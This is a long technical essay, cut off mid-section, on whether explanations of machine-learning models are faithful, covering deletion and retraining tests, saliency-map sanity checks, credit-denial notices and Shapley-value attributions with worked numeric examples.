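# Causal, Similarity-Based and Perceptual Explanations of Machine-Learning Models, and Whether They Are Faithful

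## What an explanation of a model claims, and when it is faithful

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an understandable account of why the model gave a particular output. Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model, auditors to check it for bias, and the people it affects to learn what counted against them. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant its principal reasons, and researchers have proposed using explanation methods to write these notices when a model made the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would fail this requirement, even if the applicant found it helpful.

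### A small image classifier

Suppose a programmer wants to sort photographs of birds into three classes: cardinal, blue jay and goldfinch. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The model is a function that turns these 3,072 numbers into three probabilities, one per class. A simple neural network first computes 50 intermediate numbers, called the photograph's hidden representation. Each is a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, with negative sums set to zero. The network then computes three weighted sums of these 50 numbers and rescales them into probabilities that add up to one. Counting the constant added to each sum, the network has 153,803 adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

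Each training example is a photograph labelled with its correct class, with perhaps a thousand photographs of each bird. The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so if the network gives a photograph of a cardinal a 0.9 probability of being a cardinal, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training computes this gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Many explanation methods use a different gradient, the slope of the cardinal probability with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers, to find the pixels to which the output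 is most sensitive.

This procedure doesn't require the model to use crests or feathers. The model can use any pattern in the numbers that lowers the loss, so if most of the cardinal photographs were taken in gardens with a bird feeder, it may learn to respond to feeders. The programmer can print every weight and still not know whether this has happened.

### Three explanations of one prediction

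The trained network receives a new photograph and gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.95. One possible causal explanation is that the output depends on the crest and would have been different without it. To check, the programmer paints out the crest and runs the network again. Setting an input, a concept or an internal value to a chosen level and recording what changes is called an intervention. The altered photograph, or the network's output for it, is a counterfactual when compared with the actual case. If the probability drops to 0.40, the crest made a difference of 0.55. If it stays at 0.95, the explanation is false. A causal explanation therefore consists of claims about what would happen under some change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this reading from the philosopher James Woodward.

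Another kind of explanation points to similar cases, for example that the network answered "cardinal" because the photograph resembles five particular training photographs. This depends on how resemblance is measured. Two pictures of the same bird in different corners of the frame have little in common pixel by pixel, so one might compare the network's hidden representations instead. The explanation then claims that the new photograph's representation is close to those of the five. A stronger version claims that the five photographs are responsible for the prediction, so that training without them would have lowered the probability of "cardinal". Closeness does not guarantee this, because if the training set contains a thousand cardinals, removing five similar ones may change almost nothing.

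The remaining kind of explanation uses features that people perceive, as in "the bird is red and crested". The network has no input labelled "crested", so the explainer has to connect the word to something the network computes, which is easy to get wrong. A researcher might find that the 50 hidden numbers suffice to tell crested birds from uncrested ones, and conclude that the network relies on crests. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) warn against this step in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of over 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, because a hidden representation can contain information that plays no part in the prediction. They cite an experiment in which language models encoded grammatical tense and number even though neither was relevant to the task's labels.

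These kinds overlap, since painting out the crest is also a way of testing "crested". Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, instead sort explanations by form, into simplified models that make their own predictions, scores for input features, and selected examples. They also found that papers use different names for the same property, such as robustness, stability, or even fidelity, which is a common synonym for faithfulness.

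### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. A "reasoning process" here can be as simple as the two rounds of weighted sums in the bird classifier.

Lyu and colleagues separate faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases, which also apply to the bird network. A printout of all 153,803 weights is perfectly faithful, since it is the model, but it convinces nobody because nobody can read it. Suppose instead that the programmer asks birdwatchers how they recognise a cardinal and prints their answer, "red plumage, crest, black mask", under every photograph that the network calls a cardinal. Everyone will find this convincing, but the text came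 from the birdwatchers, not the network, so it would be the same even if the network responded only to feeders. Some real systems come close to this. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an added component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each decision, and they point out that its training rewards plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Language models that write out reasons for their own answers raise the same worry, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that persuasive but unfaithful reasons can hide a model's dependence on spurious correlations.

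*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports an experiment that shows why the difference matters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students also saw explanations marking the parts of each image behind the prediction, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small and the students had all taken a machine-learning course, but it is fairly clear why the explanations helped. They exposed the fault by showing that the classifier relied on snow, which no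 zoologist would use to identify a wolf. An explanation that highlighted ears and muzzle would have looked better but left the fault hidden.

When an explanation looks wrong to people, either the model does not work as people do or the explanation describes the model inaccurately, and Lyu and colleagues note that inspecting the explanation cannot settle which. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from any assessment of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need it. They most fear a case in which a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached the prediction.

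They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read loses information, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. Users need to know how far they can rely on it, and for which tasks and kinds of input. "Red plumage" might explain the bird classifier's output well for male cardinals but poorly for females, which are mostly buff-brown. There is still no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues, writing six years later, describe it as a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and show that established tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

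### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to the model after training, such as painting out the crest. A built-in explanation is a step that the model itself uses to make its prediction. The clearest cases are models small enough to read in full. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin reports that on those data they are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that uses more than 130 factors and is widely used in the US justice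 system.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that for serious decisions people should use readable models of this kind instead of explaining black boxes. She writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. A second model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

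Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Suppose a risk model uses age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the first model's predictions fairly accurately. Using the second model to explain the first would lead to the false conclusion that the first predicts arrest because a person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, since its formula is secret.

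The claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong holds for explanations meant to replace the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with the crest painted out, the probability is 0.40", can be exactly true of the network while leaving most of it undescribed. Any readable account of a large model must leave things out, but it can still be true. Rudin's claim that readable models are only slightly less accurate is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of offences. For images, she grants that deep networks brought major gains and argues that some interpretability can be built into them without losing accuracy. On language tasks, the studies that Lyu and colleagues collected have mixed results on whether readable models are less accurate.

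Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same premise, that a readable explanation loses information, but conclude that built-in explanations need testing as much as post-hoc ones do. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that computes a weight for each word and uses the weights to combine information from the words. Because the network uses these weights, researchers took them for a built-in account of which words mattered. Later work cast doubt on that. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put minimal attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender. Although the weights were part of the model's computation, a reader who took a low weight to mean that a word was unused would have been misled.

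### What causes the output, and what causes the outcome

A causal explanation of a model can also be faithful and still mislead a reader who takes it for an explanation of the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the two kinds of explanation by treating a model's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the real things those inputs describe. For example, a bird's species causes it to have a crest, while the pixels showing that crest in a photograph help cause a classifier to answer "cardinal".

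Even inside a computer, setting an input is different from observing it. Janzing and colleagues use a model with two inputs whose output equals the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can conclude that x₁ is 1 too, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as before, the expected output stays at ½. Only setting the input shows that the model ignores x₂. Setting x₂ to 1 is an intervention, written do(x₂ = 1), which cuts x₂ off from its usual causes.

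The gap between model and world shows up in an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. A patient has a blood test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast. Measured glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Of all patients, 15% have diabetes. Suppose a model has learned this relation perfectly and receives G = 135. Bayes' rule then gives a 66% probability of diabetes if C is 60, and about 3% if C is 85. Breakfast accounts for more of the glucose in the second case, which leaves less for diabetes to account for. "More carbohydrate lowered the predicted risk" is thus a faithful explanation of the output, and a patient who concluded that a big breakfast protects against diabetes would be badly wrong, since C has no influence on Y at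 all. Martin and Haufe's point is that data alone do not exclude the mistaken reading. One needs to know which variables cause which.

So whether an explanation is good depends partly on which of the two questions someone is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* when they compared two ways of dividing a prediction among input features. The first method sets features to chosen values, as in an intervention. The second conditions on observing them, so it also credits features that merely correlate with those the model uses. For a model of loan defaults, they took the features that each method ranked highest for an applicant and reset them to average values. Resetting the first method's choices lowered the predicted risk far more, as expected if that method reflects what the model uses. They then simulated a drug response that depended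 on 40 genes out of 1,000, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Here the second method recovered more of the 40 true causes, because it also credited genes that the model had left out. The method less faithful to the model was the better guide to the biology, at least in this simulation, but the diabetes example shows that conditioning on observed values can also mislead an investigator.

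Advice to individuals mixes questions about the model with questions about the world. Rudin's example of a counterfactual explanation tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. That may be true of the model if only the debt figure changes, but an applicant who sells a car to pay the debt changes other entries on the form as well. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises counterfactual methods for ignoring such knock-on changes, and *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that explanation methods cannot account for them without assumptions about how the features influence one another. Whether paying off the debt would make the applicant less likely to default is a separate question about the applicant's finances, which rerunning the model cannot answer.

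## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

Researchers have no correct explanation of a large network's output to compare other explanations against, so they test for something that should be true if an explanation is faithful. For example, if an explanation lists the features that mattered, removing those features should change the output.

### Deleting the named features

A deletion test removes the features an explanation names and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the explanation of one verdict is a set R of words from the review. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full review x. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing models by DeYoung and colleagues, defines two scores, which keep the original class fixed:

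comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the probability fell a lot when the words were removed, so the prediction depended on them. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means that the words alone nearly reproduce the original probability. Some explanations, called feature attributions, give every word a score instead of picking out a set. The tester then takes the highest-scoring words as R, and DeYoung and colleagues average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Their seven datasets also contain passages that human annotators marked as supporting the label. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility, which the benchmark scores separately.

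The two deletion scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model with three features might score 1 with all three present, 0.4 with feature 1 alone, 0.1 with feature 2 alone, 0.5 with features 1 and 3, and 0.9 with features 2 and 3. One explanation names feature 1 and another names feature 2.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
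|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Feature 1 ranks higher on sufficiency and feature 2 ranks higher on comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. Feature 1 alone produces a higher score than feature 2 alone, but removing it barely lowers the model's score because features 2 and 3 together compensate. Feature 2 produces almost no score by itself, but removing it halves the model's score.

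Both scores ignore the size of the numbers in an attribution, apart from using them to rank the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the numbers directly. Let φ be the attribution, with one number per feature, and let I be a perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from the input. The attribution predicts that the score will drop by φ·I, which is each feature's number times the amount subtracted from it, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

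infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The best possible infidelity is zero, and the tester chooses which perturbations to average over. In the example with three features, a feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, so subtracting 1 deletes it. Deleting feature 1 lowers the output by 0.1 and deleting feature 2 lowers it by 0.5, so an attribution with φ₁ = 0.1 and φ₂ = 0.5 predicts both drops exactly. Deleting features 2 and 3 together lowers the output by 0.6, which requires φ₃ = 0.1. But deleting features 1 and 3 together lowers it by 0.9, which requires φ₃ = 0.8. No three numbers fit all four deletions, because the features interact and a sum cannot express that. Which attribution has the lowest infidelity therefore depends on which deletions the tester includes and how often. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity under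 particular perturbations. A tester therefore seems able to favour a method, even unintentionally, by choosing perturbations that suit it.

### Inputs the model never saw

Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a review with half its words missing or a photograph with grey squares over it. The output may then change because the input is strange, not because the deleted features are gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises this problem for several common deletion tests. Similarly, some of the drop after painting out the crest in the bird classifier's input may come from the paint, which the network never learned to handle.

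A partial remedy is to delete parts of the input in several ways, for instance by replacing them with blur, noise or an average colour, and to trust only effects that appear each time. *ICE* (2026) similarly recommends comparing results across types of intervention instead of reducing faithfulness to a single benchmark score. It also criticises *ERASER* for lacking statistical tests, without which a small gap between two explanation methods could be due to chance.

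Another remedy is to use only inputs that actually occur. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two such measures. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Their second measure is also called sufficiency, but it is a probability, and higher is better. If the explanation of a photograph labelled "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, sufficiency is the share of all zebra photographs that the model labels "savannah", whatever their explanations. If the model gives that label to 90 of 100 zebra photographs, sufficiency is 0.9.

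Neither measure needs an artificial input, but both depend on which inputs occur. The birdwatchers' text, "red plumage, crest, black mask", is printed under every photograph that the network calls a cardinal. Its consistency is perfect even if the network responds only to bird feeders, because every photograph with that text has the same prediction. Its sufficiency is lower if the test photographs include a cardinal on a bare branch, because the bird fits the text but the network will not call it a cardinal. If every cardinal in the test photographs sits at a feeder, sufficiency is perfect too. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this dependence and conclude that users may have to reassess faithfulness in each new setting. For example, an explanation that ignores marsupials may be adequate for an animal recogniser in North America but not in Australia. The researchers also prove that nobody can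 verify an explanation method from examples unless it gives the same explanation to many inputs, because otherwise there are no inputs with matching explanations to compare.

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) also deletes inputs, but it lets a model adapt to the deletions. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester ranks each image's pixels by an explanation method's scores, replaces the top-ranked share with uninformative values, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels. If accuracy falls sharply, the method found pixels that carried information about the label. They checked the procedure on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. When they removed the useless features first,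 accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones were left.

Retraining creates problems of its own. A new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a method always deletes the outline of the bird, the hole has the shape of a bird. Redundancy causes the opposite error. When several features carry the same information, Hooker and colleagues note, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, so a method that correctly names the one feature the original model used can look useless. *GANMEX* (2020) adds that ROAR scores a series of new models and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than what one particular model does with them. (Removing whole training examples and retraining tests a different claim, about which examples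 were responsible for a prediction.)

ROAR also seems to reward smooth-looking explanations. Because it requires retraining for each method at each step, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* applied it only to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. With three of the attribution methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Two other methods that produce smooth maps scored slightly better than the one the paper proposes. To test whether smoothness was the reason, the paper blurred its own maps, and their score rose to about the same level. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, so at least part of the gap did not reflect faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a persistent "blurriness bias" and also finds it in ROAD, a related benchmark.

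### Randomizing the model

Another check needs much less computation and no deletions. An explanation of what a model learned should change if the model had learned something else, or nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in the model randomization test, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. The paper applied the test to saliency maps, which are images that mark how relevant each pixel of a photograph was to the prediction.

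The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. For a model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and integrated gradients sums it over versions of the image that run from a blank baseline to the full picture. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network and sets negative entries to zero at each layer. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over its input, to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the result of guided backpropagation.

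In the main version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues progressively randomized a network's layers from the output to the input. One of the networks was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the trained weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the model was random. Randomizing only one layer at a time gave the same result.

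Integrated gradients and gradient × input are harder to judge. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, and they also scored as similar to the originals in numerical comparisons that ignored the sign of each pixel's score. But when the comparison took the sign into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone looking at the maps would miss. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, whose structure dominates the result, especially in images with a mostly empty background.

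A companion test randomizes the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. The shuffled labels have no real relation to the images for an explanation to show, and the network does no better than chance on new images. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, a plausible result that an analyst could have mistaken for an explanation of a working model. An analyst could make the same mistake with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from the methods that failed the tests.

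These tests give much stronger evidence when a method fails than when it passes. A map that stays the same whatever the model's weights are cannot help anyone find a fault in them. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and a procedure that turned the weights into a random pattern would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues call the tests sanity checks to run before using a method. The tests apply to any kind of explanation, including a list of similar training examples.

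Failing the model randomization test may be less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It built new tasks from images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps from the trained models highlighted the object that mattered, and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so the paper found no reason to prefer one over the other based on such checks. The original finding still stands, since guided backpropagation did give the same maps for trained and random networks on ImageNet. But if the only object in a picture also has the most edges, a faithful map and an edge detector may well agree, and a test on such images can't distinguish them.

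### Models whose reasons are known

With the two-object images, the experimenter decides which object sets the label and therefore knows where a faithful map should point. The other tests have to work around not knowing this. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same idea with the classifier they deliberately trained to recognise wolves by snow. However, a model built for a test is usually simpler than the models people want explained, so a method may do well on the test model and badly on the others. The test also depends on the training having worked, because a network may find another way to get the label right.

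*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) evaluates faithfulness tests on explanations that language models write in words, using cases where the reason for the model's answer is known. Researchers can't make an unfaithful explanation of this kind by scrambling numbers, so Zaman and Srivastava edit a fact the model relies on, either by changing its weights or by stating the new fact in its instructions. For example, one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A test's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, so guessing would get about half of them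 right.

There are three tasks besides fact-checking. In the first, a model completes analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ..." after an edit changes some countries' capitals. The model can still answer "France" because Paris is a French city, but no longer because it is the capital. In the second, the model counts the objects of some type in a list, and the edit moves one item into the category and another out, so the total stays the same. The third has 200 questions that need several steps of reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven faithfulness tests, most of them designed for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. One test, Filler Tokens, replaces the reasoning with dots. If the answer stays the same, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful, on the grounds that the model did not need it.

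An earlier version of the paper reported that all the tests often failed to beat random guessing. The published version is milder, reporting that performance varied with the task and the model and that Filler Tokens did best overall. Tests with continuous scores were generally better at picking the faithful explanation than yes-or-no tests, as one would expect if yes-or-no tests often give both explanations the same verdict. Noise could affect the continuous scores, though. The results also depend on the edits having worked. If a model answers "No" about Rihanna for a reason unrelated to the new fact, neither explanation is faithful and the pair has no right answer. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations themselves instead of using the model's own, which makes the difference within each pair clearer than it would be in practice.

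### What a test takes an explanation to claim

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation qualities such as faithfulness, brevity and stability. It sorts the measures into 41 groups of similar ones, but finds no standard protocol and no consensus on which measures to use. Many studies still support an explanation method with a few examples that look right.

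The measures may not even be imperfect readings of one quantity. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and found that measures of saliency maps do not capture the same notion of fidelity. Their own proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the example involves no odd behaviour. They then compare three attributions of the same output:

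| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution does best on each test. The first attribution assigns each feature the exact drop in score when that feature alone is removed, so its infidelity is zero, but the model scores only 1 when given just the two features this attribution ranks highest.

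To find where the tests disagree, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three components. The first is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model and how often each one occurs. The second is the assessment rule, which defines a good response to each alteration, such as a large or small drop in the score. The third is the way of combining the results into one number, usually an average but sometimes a correlation. They rewrite eight published tests in this form and show that the rewritten versions rank explanations exactly as the originals do. For example, comprehensiveness uses a single comparison in which the named words are deleted, and a large drop counts as good, while sufficiency uses one in which only the named words are left, and a small drop counts as good.

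They conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, and it can only be accurate if it makes a definite claim. A list of words does not, since it could mean that the prediction depended on those words or that those words were enough to produce it. In the example with three features, "feature 2" is the better answer if the list is meant to show what the prediction depended on, and "feature 1" is better if it is meant to show what was enough to produce it. On this view, the tests measure different things, so making them more precise will not make them agree. One has to decide what the explanation is for, and then choose the test that matches the claim a user will take from it.

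The argument is convincing for explanations that list or score input features, which is the scope they set. Their further point, that the tests share one standard of accuracy, depends partly on their choice of tests. The framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. This excludes ROAR, as they acknowledge, and also any test that examines the computation inside the model. Two models can give the same score to every input and compute it differently, and all eight tests would treat them alike. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the computation would say the disagreement is about what faithfulness is, and not only how to specify it.

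### The case of credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. The official commentary on the rules forbids leaving out a principal reason for the rejection, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed one in 2022. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its average effect on the score when the factors switch from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, over all possible orders. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

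This procedure requires choosing a reference profile. The notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. The commentary supports them, because one of its two sample methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A notice should also help applicants see where they fell short, and a comparison with an ideal borrower does that badly. The bank's method allows a reference near the line, but the researchers' own illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable.

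The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilization, meaning they use much of their available credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 evenly between credit history and utilization, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure was an error in the applicant's file, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

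This counts against dividing joint effects, at least if the notice is meant to help people find mistakes. But ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can also go wrong. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor is counted as causing it, and the notice would mention neither. The law doesn't settle which ranking to use, because it requires the lender to name the principal reasons but not to say how much each one contributed.

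## Dividing a prediction among input features by intervention

The shares in the bank's method for credit-denial notices are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among members who contribute unequally. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised the idea for machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP, which treats the features as the members and the prediction as their earnings. Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about what value to assign the model's output when some features are unknown. If features are correlated, that choice can determine which of them gets the credit.

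### The Shapley value

Let f be a model with M features and x the input to explain. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features, meant as the model's output when only the features in S are known. With all features known, v is the actual prediction f(x). With none known, it is the model's average output. Now take the features in some order and make them known one at a time. The contribution of feature j in that order is the change in v when j joins, and its Shapley value φⱼ is the average of this change over all orders:

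φⱼ = sum over all S without j of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Two features have only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

where ∅ is the empty set.

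The formula is appealing because it gives the only division with all four properties set out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal shares. A feature that never changes v gets zero (the dummy property). If two value functions are added together, their shares add too. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model predicts the probability that a particular person will crash a car, and the Shapley values add up to the difference between that probability and the average for everyone with a driving licence.

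All four properties concern v, and they guarantee nothing about f until someone has chosen how to get v from f. This choice is needed because most models cannot run with a feature missing.

The computation needed for an exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead, and is much more likely to pick very small or very large ones. It then fits the φ values by weighted least squares. To estimate v(S), it takes rows from the training data, replaces the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs.

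### Three ways to treat an absent feature

Kernel SHAP's procedure computes the marginal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where E is an average over the data. It fixes the known features and draws the others independently of them. The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages only over cases in which the known features have the values in x, so the known features inform the estimate of the rest. The causal value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the known features in the world and lets their effects on the other features follow a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects.

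Suppose a model returns feature 1 and ignores feature 2, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1, and the average output is 0. All three treatments give v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 1, so they can differ only in v({2}). Substituting these values into the formulas gives φ₁ = 1 − v({2})/2 and φ₂ = v({2})/2.

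With marginal values, setting feature 2 to 1 leaves the expected value of feature 1 at 0. With conditional values, observing that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected value of feature 1 to 0.8. With causal values, the expected value of feature 1 depends on why the two features are correlated.

| Treatment of the absent feature | v({2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
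| Causal, feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, a third variable causes both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the right definition, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately is a mistake. They treat the program's inputs as separate from the real features those inputs describe, so changing one input does not affect the others. The expected output after an intervention on the program's inputs therefore equals the marginal expectation, which can be computed without a causal graph of the world.

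In the example, the program never reads feature 2, yet conditional values give it 0.4. This doesn't violate the dummy property, which applies to the value function v rather than to the model. Under the conditional value function, v({2}) is 0.8 and v(∅) is 0, so feature 2 contributes to the game. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a nonzero conditional value doesn't imply that the model depends on the feature. I see nothing in the example that adequately answers this objection for someone who wants to know what the model computed.

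The reply comes from other models.

 We can see how by looking at the inputs on which the marginal method runs them.

### Inputs that cannot occur

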